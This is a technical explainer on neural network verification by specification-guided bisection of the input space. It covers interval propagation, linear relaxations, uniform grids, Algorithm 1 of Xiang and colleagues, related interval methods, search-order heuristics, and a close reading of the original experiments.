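# Specification-guided partitioning of the input space in neural network verification

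## Output bounds, conservatism and the cost of a uniform grid

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. The set is usually continuous, such as all the joint angles a robot arm can take or all the images that differ from a photograph by a small amount in each pixel. Testing can check only a sample of these infinitely many inputs, and it can miss failures between the samples because even well-trained networks sometimes react badly to very slight changes in their inputs.

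Specification-guided partitioning is one family of methods for closing those gaps. A program cuts the input set into boxes and computes, for each box, a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from it. It then cuts further only those boxes whose output regions overlap the forbidden outputs. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, presented this as an improvement on their earlier method, which cut every input into equal intervals. The computation saved depends on how the output regions are calculated, why they are usually too large, and how much work it takes to shrink them with uniform cuts.

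### The verification question

A feedforward network turns an input vector into an output vector in layers. A layer takes the vector x from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a fixed activation function φ to each component:

x′ = φ(Wx + b)

Each component of x′ is the output of one neuron. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Others are the tanh and logistic functions. All three are monotone, meaning that a larger z never gives a smaller φ(z), and the methods below rely on this. Output layers often have no activation function, which is equivalent to φ(z) = z.

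The specification is a requirement on the network's outputs for all inputs in some set X, and the outputs it forbids make up the unsafe set U. The network f is safe exactly when f(X), the set of all its outputs on X, has no point in common with U. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives a robot arm example in which f predicts the position of the arm's end from two joint angles, and U is everything outside a permitted rectangle. Xiang, Tran and Johnson ran the trained network on 5,000 random pairs of angles and saw no unsafe position, but they pointed out that this is not enough to call the network safe.

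For ReLU networks, f(X) can in principle be computed exactly, because the network is a linear map on any region where every neuron stays either active (z positive) or inactive (z negative). However, a layer of k neurons can split a single polytope into as many as 2^k pieces, and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the number of pieces then grows exponentially with depth. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the exact problem as NP-complete even for ReLU networks, with solve times that are often prohibitive at reasonable sizes.

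Most verifiers therefore compute an output bound, a set B that certainly contains f(X) and may contain more. If B does not intersect U, neither does f(X), and the network is safe. If B does intersect U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain real outputs or only points that the network never produces. Proving the network unsafe requires an actual input in X whose output lies in U. This is why the 2017 algorithm of Xiang and colleagues has three possible answers: safe, unsafe and uncertain.

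### Interval propagation

The cheapest bounding method in common use is interval propagation. It starts from a box, in which each input xⱼ ranges over its own interval from lⱼ to uⱼ, and pushes that box through the network one layer at a time. Neuron i first forms the weighted sum zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ. To make the sum as small as possible, put every input with a positive weight at the bottom of its interval and every input with a negative weight at the top. The reverse choice makes it as large as possible:

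min zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼlⱼ if Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, otherwise Wᵢⱼuⱼ)

max zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼuⱼ if Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, otherwise Wᵢⱼlⱼ)

Because φ is monotone, the neuron's output lies between φ(min zᵢ) and φ(max zᵢ). The intervals for all the neurons in a layer form a new box, which is the input to the next layer. The last layer's box is the output bound. Computing it takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times.

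(Anyone implementing this from the original papers should be careful with the printed equations. The version in the specification-guided paper leaves out the final application of φ. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, apply φ but put the bias inside the sum, which would add it once per input. The surrounding text makes the intended formula clear in both cases.)

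For a single neuron fed directly by the inputs these intervals are exact, since some corner of the box attains each end. The error enters when a later layer combines several neurons. Take this small network on the unit square, where x₁ and x₂ each range over [0,1]:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁

The network has three hidden neurons. The first two apply ReLU to differences that each range over [−1,1], so their outputs range over [0,1]. The third is ReLU(x₁), which equals x₁ because x₁ ranges over [0,1]. Adding the three output intervals gives the output bound [0,3].

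The true maximum of y is 2. The two ReLU terms add up to |x₁ − x₂|, so y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₁, which is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Reaching 3 would require x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 for the first ReLU and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 for the second at the same time. Interval propagation doesn't rule this out because it passes only each neuron's range to the output layer, without the inputs that produce each value. It therefore treats the two neurons as if each had its own independent copy of the inputs they share.

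The bound [0,3] can overlap the unsafe set whether or not the network is safe. If the specification forbids outputs of 2.5 and above, the network is safe despite the overlap. If it forbids outputs of 1.5 and above, the network is unsafe, because the input (1, 0) produces a forbidden output.

### How large the error can get

Excess width measures how conservative an output bound is. It is the width of the bound minus the width of the true output set. The width of a box is the length of its longest side, and the width of any other set is the width of the smallest box around it. In the example, the true outputs fill [0,2], so the excess width is 3 − 2 = 1.

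Xiang and colleagues give a guarantee in the specification-guided paper: the excess width is at most γ times the width of the input box, where γ is a constant of the network. A direct argument goes layer by layer. Suppose a layer receives a box of width w. The weighted sum zᵢ ranges over an interval of length Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ), and since no side of the box is longer than w, this is at most w times Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|, the sum of the absolute weights in row i. The largest such row sum in the matrix is its infinity norm, ‖W‖∞. The activation function can then stretch the interval by no more than its Lipschitz constant ξ, the steepest slope it ever has (1 for ReLU and tanh, ¼ for the logistic function). The box leaving the layer therefore has width at most ξ‖W‖∞w. Repeating this through all m layers gives

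excess width ≤ width of the output bound ≤ γw, with γ = ξ₁‖W₁‖∞ × ξ₂‖W₂‖∞ × … × ξₘ‖Wₘ‖∞

The first inequality drops the width of the true output set, but the guarantee still cannot be improved in general. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0,1] always outputs 0, while interval propagation returns [−1,1]. The excess width is 2, which equals γ = 1 × 2.

The paper does not specify which matrix norm it uses, and the choice matters because its guarantee can fail under the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches Euclidean length. A reader might choose that norm because it is often smaller. Consider the matrix that rotates the plane by 45 degrees, with rows (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707). Its spectral norm is 1 because rotation preserves length, but the smallest upright box around the rotated unit square is 1.414 wide. One such layer therefore breaks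 the claim that widths grow by at most the norm. Four such layers in a row, with no activation function, also break the claim about excess width. Together they rotate the square by 180 degrees, so the true output set has width 1, but interval propagation draws a new box around a tilted square at each layer and reaches a width of 1.414⁴ = 4. The excess is 3, while the spectral norm gives a bound of 1. Each row of the matrix has absolute sum 1.414, so the infinity norm gives γ = 4 and the guarantee holds.

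For the small example network, the row sums give γ = 2 × 3 = 6, while the actual excess on the unit square is 1. The bound tends to be much looser in deep networks because γ is a product, so six layers with row sums of 5 give 15,625. The weights of a trained network are fixed, so γ is fixed too, and with interval propagation a verifier can force the excess width down only by using smaller boxes.

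### Linear relaxations

The other remedy is a better bounding method. Symbolic intervals, introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), carry linear expressions in the original inputs from layer to layer, so that an x₁ in one neuron can cancel a −x₁ in another. As *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the method replaces these expressions with numeric bounds only at unstable neurons, the ReLU neurons that are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Both difference neurons in the example are unstable on the full square, so the bound stays at [0,3]. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), keeps a linear expression even for unstable neurons by bounding each activation function between two straight lines.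 For a ReLU whose argument z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Substituting the lines backwards from the output layer bounds the output between two linear functions of the inputs, whose extremes over a box have a closed formula. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. They add up to 1, so y ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

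Output bounds are much looser on larger networks. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, compared bounding methods on randomly initialised networks, scoring each output region by an approximation error that is 0 for a perfect fit. On networks with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, the average error for the convex hull of the outputs was 9.06 with interval propagation and 1.55 with CROWN. On much deeper networks, the errors were about 107,000 and 574. CROWN is far tighter in both cases, but its bound on the deeper networks is still useless. Everett also points out that relaxations loosen as the input set grows. At z = 0, the upper line is |l|u/(u − l) above the ReLU it replaces, and that gap grows as the interval from l to u widens. Smaller boxes therefore help with relaxations too, and the choice of bounding method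 is largely separate from the choice of how to partition the input set.

### The uniform grid

The obvious way to get smaller boxes is to divide every input range equally finely. The output bound for the whole input set is then the union of the bounds for each box. In the example network, halving both input ranges produces four boxes. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the two boxes with x₁ ≤ ½ and 2 on the two with x₁ ≥ ½. The union is [0,2], which is the true range, so a specification that forbids outputs of 2.5 and above can now be proved.

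The 2017 method of Xiang and colleagues is a uniform grid with a bounding method of its own. It covers the input set with equal cells, each containing the inputs within a radius δ of a centre point in every coordinate, and treats each cell in two steps:

1. Run the network on the centre of the cell.
2. Compute what the authors call the maximum sensitivity, a number ε that bounds how far any output coordinate can move when the input moves by at most δ.

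All outputs on the cell lie within ε of the output at the centre. The computation of ε goes layer by layer, much like interval propagation. For each neuron, it finds the smallest and largest weighted sums, applies the activation function to both, and takes the larger deviation from the neuron's value at the centre. The largest deviation in the layer then becomes the radius for every neuron in that layer.

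That last step loosens the bound. With the whole unit square as a single cell, the example network has output ½ at the centre (½, ½), and its three hidden neurons deviate by at most 1, 1 and ½. The method rounds all three up to 1, and the output layer adds them to give ε = 3. The resulting bound is [−2.5, 3.5], twice as wide as the [0, 3] from interval propagation and exactly as wide as γ allows. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes two tighter variants. In one, each neuron keeps its own radius. In the other, each neuron keeps its own pair of end points, which is the same as interval propagation. Xiang and Johnson made the same change within the grid framework. They divide input i into Mᵢ equal segments and run interval propagation on each of the M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ boxes.

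The grid works for any monotone activation function, one can process its boxes in parallel, and each box stays a single box through the network, whereas exact methods multiply their pieces at every layer. With two inputs, it also takes little computation. In one example, on a network with five hidden neurons, Xiang and colleagues covered a unit square with 25 cells in 0.044 seconds and 1,600 cells in 0.251 seconds. When the answer is "uncertain", one halves the radius and tries again. In another of their examples, on a strip of inputs, 15 cells of radius 0.1 left the answer uncertain, and 60 cells of half that radius proved the network safe.

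Each halving, though, multiplies the number of boxes by 2 for every input. Cutting n inputs into k intervals each produces kⁿ boxes. For a grid with 334 intervals per input, the resolution behind a baseline in the 2018 paper, the count goes like this:

| Inputs | Boxes in the grid |
|---|---|
| 2 | 111,556 |
| 3 | about 37 million |
| 4 | about 12 billion |
| 9 | about 5 × 10²² |

Even with only nine inputs, as in a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, a machine that bounded a million boxes per second would need more than a billion years to finish the grid. A coarser grid has limited benefit, because one cut per input still makes 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs. According to the survey, with many inputs a tight estimate needs a prohibitive number of boxes, and a sparse partition is overly conservative.

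The margin at an input is the distance from the network's output there to the unsafe set, measured in the largest coordinate. Suppose an input has margin d and lies in a box of width w. The output bound on the box contains the output at that input and is at most γw wide, so it cannot reach the unsafe set if γw is less than d. Any box narrower than d/γ is therefore small enough. But d varies over the input set, often greatly, and a uniform grid uses the same width everywhere. To guarantee a proof by this argument alone, that width must be small enough for the smallest margin, even where the outputs are far from the unsafe set.

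Even the four-box proof above contains some of this waste. On the left half of the square, where x₁ ≤ ½, interval propagation gives the bound [0, 2] without any cut in x₂, which already excludes every output of 2.5 or more. Only the right half, with its bound of [0.5, 2.5], needed a second cut, so three boxes would have been enough.

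## The bisection loop driven by the specification

The three-box proof above needs someone to look at the bound on each half of the square and cut only the half that fails. Algorithm 1 in the 2018 paper by Xiang and colleagues automates that decision. Its inputs are a network, an input set X, a specification and a tolerance ε > 0, and it keeps a list of boxes still to be settled. It runs as follows:

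1. Find the smallest box that contains X, compute its output bound and put it on the list.
2. If the list is empty, return "safe". Otherwise take a box off the list.
3. If the box's output bound misses the unsafe set, close the box and go back to step 2.
4. If the bound meets the unsafe set and the box is no wider than ε, return "uncertain".
5. If the bound meets the unsafe set and the box is wider than ε, bisect it. Compute an output bound for each half that contains part of X, add those halves to the list and go back to step 2.

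The check on X in step 5 matters only when X is not a box. If X is a disc, for instance, some of the smaller boxes near the corners lie wholly outside it, and the algorithm drops them. The paper leaves the implementer to choose which box to take in step 2 and which side to cut in step 5.

Take the example network again, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ on the unit square, and forbid every output of 2.05 or more. The true maximum is 2, so the network is safe with a smallest margin of 0.05. With interval propagation as the bounding method, and cuts through the longest side (x₁ in case of a tie), the run looks like this:

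| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Output bound | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | cut on x₁ |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | close |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0.5, 2.5] | cut on x₂ |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 2] | close |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 2] | close |

The final partition has one box fewer than the 2 × 2 grid, but the algorithm computed five output bounds to reach it, and the grid needs only four. The guided method therefore does slightly more work on this tiny problem, unless one also counts the failed attempt with a single box that would precede the grid.

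Each cut replaces one box with two, so a run on a box-shaped input set that ends with N final boxes has made N − 1 cuts and examined 2N − 1 boxes. The guided partition therefore needs fewer bound computations than the grid only if it ends with less than about half as many boxes. It often does, as the original experiments show. A count of "boxes" can mean either the final boxes or all the boxes examined. Both counts also depend on the side chosen for each cut. Starting with x₂ here would have led to four final boxes and seven examined.

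### Why "safe" is a proof

Throughout the run, each input in X lies either in a closed box or in a box on the list. This is true at the start, when the list holds one box containing all of X. Closing a box keeps it true, and so does bisecting one, because the two halves together cover the original box and the algorithm drops a half only if it contains nothing from X. When the list is empty, every input in X must therefore lie in a closed box. The output for that input lies inside the box's output bound, which does not intersect the unsafe set, so no input in X produces an unsafe output.

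The argument requires only that the bounds contain all the true outputs, so interval propagation, a linear relaxation, or a mixture of the two would work. The loop can also cut each box in any way, provided that the halves together cover the whole box.

The algorithm must also terminate, and this does depend on the cutting rule. If it always cuts the longest side, it never cuts a side that is already ε or shorter. Starting from a box of width w₀ with n inputs, it can halve each side at most ⌈log₂(w₀/ε)⌉ times, so every box is at most n⌈log₂(w₀/ε)⌉ cuts from the first. On the unit square with ε = 0.01, the algorithm makes at most seven halvings per side and 14 cuts in a row, producing no more than 16,384 final boxes.

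A rule that cut only x₁ would give no such limit. The boxes would become thinner without ever reaching the tolerance, because their longest side would stay the same. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, characterised the rules that allow this kind of search to converge, and found that all four rules they studied are among them.

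### What "uncertain" leaves open

The algorithm returns "uncertain" when it reaches a box no wider than ε whose output bound still intersects the unsafe set. This overlap proves neither safety nor a violation. The 2017 grid method could return "unsafe", but Algorithm 1 never runs the network on an actual input, so it cannot produce a counterexample. If the network is unsafe, the output bound of any box containing a violating input always intersects the unsafe set, so the algorithm returns "uncertain" for every ε.

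Xiang and colleagues suggest trying again with a smaller ε. Whether this can work depends on d, the smallest margin over X. As with the grid, interval propagation proves any box narrower than d/γ safe, so a tolerance ε below d/γ guarantees the answer "safe".

This guarantee can be very pessimistic. In the example, d = 0.05 and γ = 6, so it requires a tolerance below 0.0083, but the run in the table would succeed with any tolerance below 1. In practice d is unknown, so a user who gets "uncertain" at ε = 0.01 and again at ε = 0.001 cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or is safe with a very small margin.

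With a margin of zero, there may be no tolerance that works. The earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0 on [0, 1], so it is safe under a specification that forbids all positive outputs, but 0 is on the boundary of the unsafe set. Interval propagation gives the bound [−w, w] on every box of width w, and that contains positive numbers however small w is. If the specification instead forbids outputs of 0.001 and above, ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 boxes narrower than 0.001, and interval propagation verifies all of them.

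When X is closed and bounded, a safe network can have zero margin only if the unsafe set excludes part of its own boundary, as the set of all positive outputs does. If the unsafe set includes its whole boundary, the outputs of a safe network are a positive distance from it, and the loop can prove safety with a small enough ε. A proof is sometimes possible even with zero margin. If the specification for the example network forbids outputs strictly above 2, the three boxes in the table still prove that the network satisfies it, because their highest upper bound is exactly 2.

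Other verifiers also need more computation when a property holds by only a small margin. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, varied the margin of a property on a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units. Properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy to settle, and those with small margins were significantly harder. All the solvers they compared showed a similar trend, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the problem than from any particular method.

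### Older versions of the loop

Little in this loop is specific to neural networks. Xiang and colleagues say that the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, which finds the global minimum of a function over a box, inspired it. The algorithm keeps a list of smaller boxes, each with an interval that contains all the function's values on that box, sorted by the intervals' lower ends in ascending order. It repeatedly removes the first box, splits it and inserts the pieces in order. The first box's lower end is always a lower bound for the minimum, and the algorithm stops when that box's interval is narrow enough. Van Emden and Moa, in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic*, describe the resulting subdivision as adaptive, since boxes far from the minimum tend not to be split.

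Verification becomes a minimisation problem once the specification is expressed as a single number that is positive for permitted outputs, such as 2.05 − y in the example. The network is safe if the minimum is positive. Bunel and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, a few layers added to the end of the network can compute such a number for any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs joined by "and" and "or".

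Suppose now that Moore–Skelboe runs on this number and stops as soon as the lowest lower bound on its list is positive. A box that Algorithm 1 would close has a positive lower bound, so it comes after every box that still fails, and the run stops before reaching it. With the same bounding method and cutting rule, the two algorithms therefore cut exactly the same boxes when the proof succeeds. Xiang and colleagues adopted the cycle of bounding and bisecting, but replaced the search for a minimum with a yes-or-no test against the unsafe set and left out the sorting.

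Algorithm 1 also drops a useful feature of one of van Emden and Moa's variants. When a user asks for more precision than the computer's arithmetic allows, that variant still returns the best lower bound it can reach. Algorithm 1 returns only "uncertain", although its list contains similar information. After the first cut in the example, the largest upper end of any bound is 2.5, which proves that y never exceeds 2.5 even if the run stops there.

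Set inversion is an even closer match, though the 2018 paper does not cite it. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, wanted to find all the parameter values for which a model agrees with measured data to within known error limits. In general terms, the task is to find every x for which f(x) lies in a given set Y. Their algorithm, SIVIA, computes an interval bound on f over each box and acts on one of three results:

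- If the bound lies entirely inside Y, every point of the box is a solution, and SIVIA adds the box to a list of solutions.
- If the bound misses Y, no point of the box is a solution, and SIVIA discards the box.
- Otherwise SIVIA bisects the box, or sets it aside as indeterminate once it is no wider than the tolerance.

If f is the network and Y is the unsafe set, SIVIA computes the set of unsafe inputs. Algorithm 1 is SIVIA without the first test and with an early stop, and both changes lose information. Suppose the example's specification forbids outputs of 1.95 and above, so that the network is unsafe near the corner (1, 0). The box with sides of 1/64 in that corner has an output bound of about [1.953, 2], which lies wholly in the unsafe set. SIVIA would report the entire box as unsafe, while Algorithm 1 would keep splitting it until the pieces reached the tolerance.

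The early stop matters when the network is safe except in a few places. SIVIA continues past its indeterminate boxes, so the user learns which parts of the input set are settled. Algorithm 1 stops at the first box that is too narrow to cut, and the rest of its list may contain large regions that one more bound computation would have settled.

Jaulin and Walter thought their method was realistic for problems with fewer than about ten parameters. They said its main limitation was that computing time increases exponentially with the number of parameters, and the network version has the same limitation.

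Xiang and colleagues draw a third analogy, with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues published in 2000 for checking hardware and software designs. The checker first tries to prove the property on a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real system. If the proof fails, the checker produces a candidate counterexample and replays it on the real system. The search ends if the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the checker refines the model just enough to exclude it. Algorithm 1 also adds detail only where a coarse proof has failed, but it has no step that corresponds to the replay.

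### Looking for violations inside open boxes

Before cutting an open box, the loop can run the network on one or more inputs that lie in both the box and X. If any of them produces a forbidden output, the loop stops and returns "unsafe" with that input. The inputs must be checked for membership in X because boxes at the edge of a rounded input set contain points that the specification doesn't cover.

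Bunel and colleagues had built this into a verifier a year before Algorithm 1 appeared. One version of their method, BaB-input, bisects the input box along its longest edge, computes a lower bound for each half with a linear relaxation, and evaluates the network at random points in each half. It stops at the first violation. They treat the procedure as branch and bound, a standard optimisation scheme that repeatedly bounds a problem, discards the parts the bounds settle, and splits the rest. Algorithm 1 is branch and bound with only one of the two bounds, because it limits how bad the outputs can be but does not search for the worst output the network actually reaches.

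Sampling and cutting help each other. If outputs of 1.95 and above are forbidden, the unsafe inputs in the example form a triangle at the corner (1, 0) that covers 1/1,600 of the square, so a random point hits it once in 1,600 tries on average. The bounds soon exclude the other three quarters of the square, which improves the odds to one in 400, and further cuts improve them again. But the choice of test points can matter more than their number. Testing the corners of the first box finds a violation immediately, while testing the centre of each box finds one only after ten cuts in a row towards (1, 0).

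Many bounding methods produce a good candidate counterexample as a by-product. A linear relaxation's bound is worst at some input, and the verifier can run the real network on that input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as part of standard branch and bound. If the network satisfies the specification there, the candidate is a false alarm, and the verifier splits the problem.

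Even with such a search, some boxes can remain "uncertain". If the specification forbids outputs of 2 and above, the only unsafe input in the example is the point (1, 0). Random sampling will almost never hit that point, so the box containing it will stay "uncertain" however many times the loop splits it.

### The order of visits

Step 2 of Algorithm 1 can take the boxes in any order. The order does not affect the number of bounds computed in a complete proof, provided that the cutting rule depends only on the box being cut. Whether a box closes depends only on its own output bound, so the first box determines the whole tree of later ones, and a proof has to visit all of them. The worked example takes five boxes whichever order is used.

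Ordinary minimisation is different because finding a good point early can save work. As van Emden and Moa explain, later versions of Moore–Skelboe discard any box whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound found so far, and a good early point lowers that upper bound. In verification, the specification fixes the threshold before the run starts. The argument also fails for verifiers that carry information from one part of the search to another. Reluplex and Planet, two early tools for ReLU networks, learn combinations of splits that cannot contain a counterexample and use them to prune other parts of the search, so the search order could change their total work.

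The order in which the algorithm takes boxes does affect memory use. If it always takes the newest box, the list holds at most one waiting box for each cut on the current path, plus the current box. On the unit square with ε = 0.01, that is at most 15 boxes. Taking the oldest box first could leave thousands waiting. SIVIA takes the newest first, and Jaulin and Walter found that its memory needs stayed "surprisingly limited" even with many parameters.

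The effect is larger on unsafe networks, where a single violation ends the run. If outputs of 1.95 and above are forbidden, both halves of the example square remain undecided after the first cut, with upper bounds of 2 and 2.5. All the violations are in the half with the higher bound. Starting with the other half requires computing two more bounds, both 1.5, and finds no violation. Taking the box with the worst bound first, as Moore–Skelboe does and as Bunel and colleagues did, is a sensible guess, but a box can have a bad bound simply because it is large.

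Two recent methods try to correct for this. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each open subproblem by

λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × p/p_min

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network. The number p is the verifier's lower bound on how far the outputs stay on the permitted side. It is negative for an open subproblem, and dividing it by the most negative value, p_min, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ balances the two terms. Greater depth raises the score because the bound becomes less conservative with each split, so one that still fails after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation. The tool, ABONN, mostly explores branches with higher scores but also explores some neglected ones. On 552 problems, it ran up to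 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 24.7 times faster on those for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Those are best cases, and they don't separate proofs from violations. Oliva, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built on the same score, provides a cleaner test. One of its baselines uses the same bounding method and splitting rule but visits subproblems first come, first served, so the two differ essentially only in the order of visits. The test set had 690 problems on five image classifiers. Oliva took about as long as the baseline where the network met its specification, as expected from the argument above, but was clearly faster where the network violated it. Over all problems, its greedy version had a median speed-up of 2.2 and a maximum of 81. On one CIFAR-10 network, it settled 154 of 173 problems within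 the limit of 1,000 seconds, while the baseline settled 42.

Both tools split on neurons, fixing an unstable neuron as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. These gains may differ in size when the input space is split instead, but the reasoning about order applies to any tree of subproblems.

A wrong guess can also slow verification. In its worst case, on an MNIST network, Oliva's greedy version took roughly 50 times as long as the baseline. A second version picks branches at random, often at first and less often as the run proceeds, and can be restarted with a different random seed. On 34 problems with known violations, repeated runs of this version found several violations that ABONN had missed. ABONN failed to find one of these even after running past the time limit.

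## What the original experiments measured

In the 2018 paper, Xiang and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on three networks: one with random weights, one that models a robot arm, and one that classifies handwritten digits. On the first two, they compared it with their 2017 uniform-grid method. Algorithm 1 proved safety in all three cases.

| | Random network | Robot arm | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
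| Inputs | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Free inputs | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Hidden neurons | 5 layers of 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Algorithm 1 | 4,095 boxes, 21.45 s | 15 boxes, 0.27 s | 512 bisections, no time given |
| Uniform grid | 111,556 boxes, 294.37 s | 729 boxes, no time given | not run |

The paper reports only these totals. The ratios and per-box times that follow are calculated from them, except for figures attributed to the authors.

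### The random network

Each input of the random network ranges from −5 to 5, and the specification forbids any output whose two coordinates are both 1 or more. A box therefore needs no further splitting once the upper bound on either coordinate falls below 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, Algorithm 1 needed 3.67% as many boxes as the grid and 7.28% as much time. The paper's introduction summarizes these ratios as "about 3%-7%", and the higher figure is closer to what a user would notice because it measures running time.

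It is hard to say how much of this saving comes from the partition, because the two methods also compute their bounds differently. Algorithm 1 uses interval propagation, while the grid method of Xiang and colleagues uses the looser sensitivity bound, with one radius for each layer. Testing a grid with interval propagation would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that test.

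Comparing the guided partition with grids made by repeated halving still puts limits on what it contributed, if Algorithm 1 always cuts the longest side. A grid with cells as small as the partition's smallest box would also have proved the network safe, because interval propagation never gives a looser bound on part of a box than on the whole. A grid one cut coarser would have failed, because one of its cells is the box that Algorithm 1 had to cut to make that smallest one. The size of the grid needed therefore depends only on the largest number of cuts made to reach any one box. That number is at least 12, because there are 4,095 final boxes, and the tolerance allows at most 20. The grid would have between 2¹² = 4,096 and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, so the guided partition alone could have reduced the number of boxes by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 256. Xiang and colleagues describe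 boxes that are clearly finer near the unsafe set, which makes the low end unlikely, but they don't give the size of the smallest box.

The baseline grid may also have been finer than necessary. Its 334 intervals per input make cells about 0.03 wide, and the paper does not report whether a coarser grid failed. The comparison uses only one random network, so it does not show how much the saving would vary with different random weights.

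### Does 4,095 count final boxes?

A bisection run with L final boxes examines 2L − 1 boxes in total, and it isn't obvious whether the paper's figure of 4,095 counts only the final boxes or all of them. The running times suggest that it counts only the final boxes. Algorithm 1 took 5.24 milliseconds per reported box, about twice the grid's 2.64. If 4,095 is the number of final boxes, the program computed 8,189 bounds at 2.62 milliseconds each, almost exactly the grid's rate. The wording also suggests this, since the paper describes partitioning the input set into 4,095 interval sets and plots the same number of output boxes.

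However, 4,095 is 2¹² − 1 and the robot arm's 15 is 2⁴ − 1, which are the totals of all boxes examined in runs that end with 2,048 and 8 final boxes. This doesn't really explain the pattern, because a partition that adapts to the specification has no reason to end on an exact power of two either. The timing match isn't conclusive, since the two methods run different code on each box. The reported counts seem more likely to be final boxes than all boxes examined.

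On that reading, the number of bounds computed falls by a factor of 14, which agrees with the saving in time. If 4,095 includes the boxes that were later cut, the number of bounds falls by a factor of 27. The measured times are the same in both cases.

### The robot arm

In the robot-arm problem, each of the two joint angles ranges from 60 to 120 degrees. The network's training data covered only angles from 75 to 105 degrees, and a proof is useful because this leaves out three quarters of the input square. The specification requires the horizontal coordinate to stay between −14 and 3 and the vertical coordinate between 1 and 17. Algorithm 1 proved this with 15 boxes, compared with the paper's figure of 729 for the grid.

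The number 729 comes from the 2017 paper, where Xiang and colleagues tried two cell sizes. With a radius of 0.05, they needed 11 × 11 = 121 cells to cover the square, and the answer was still uncertain. Verification succeeded when they reduced the radius to 0.02, which required 27 × 27 = 729 cells. They didn't test any sizes in between, so a grid of 12 × 12 = 144 cells might have worked. The saving in boxes is therefore between 10-fold and 49-fold.

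Even that range includes the effect of the better bounding method. With fifteen final boxes, at least one must result from four or more successive cuts. If none took more than four, a 4 × 4 grid with interval propagation would have proved the same property with 16 boxes, and nearly all of the saving would come from the better bounds.

The guided method may not have saved any time here. The 2017 grid method covered 1,600 cells in 0.251 seconds on another network of exactly this shape, so 729 cells probably took less than the 0.27 seconds that Algorithm 1 took for 15 boxes. The two timings may come from different computers, though. Algorithm 1 also took 18 milliseconds per box, more than three times as long per box as on the much larger random network, which suggests that most of the 0.27 seconds was fixed startup time.

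### The digit classifier

The third network takes greyscale images of 20 × 20 pixels, so it has 400 inputs. It has one hidden layer of 25 neurons and one output for each digit. Xiang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 MNIST images and report an accuracy of about 97.5%. The specification requires the predicted digit to stay the same when every pixel in a 3 × 3 patch at the top left corner shifts by up to 0.5 in either direction.

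Algorithm 1 proved this for one image of a 2 after 512 bisections. It then verified all 5,000 images, but the paper gives no box counts or times for those runs. With a 4 × 4 patch the property is false, because some change to those 16 pixels makes the network classify the 2 as a 1. Algorithm 1 cannot return a counterexample, so another search must have found this one, and the result doesn't show how well the method handles 16 free inputs.

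The figure of 400 inputs makes the problem sound much larger than it is. For a given image, 391 of the pixels are fixed, and the weighted sum in hidden neuron i splits into two parts:

zᵢ = Σ_free Wᵢⱼxⱼ + (Σ_fixed Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

The part in brackets is constant, so a verifier can compute it once and treat it as the neuron's bias. This leaves a network with nine inputs and 25 hidden neurons. Partitioning would be no harder for a million-pixel image in which only nine pixels could change.

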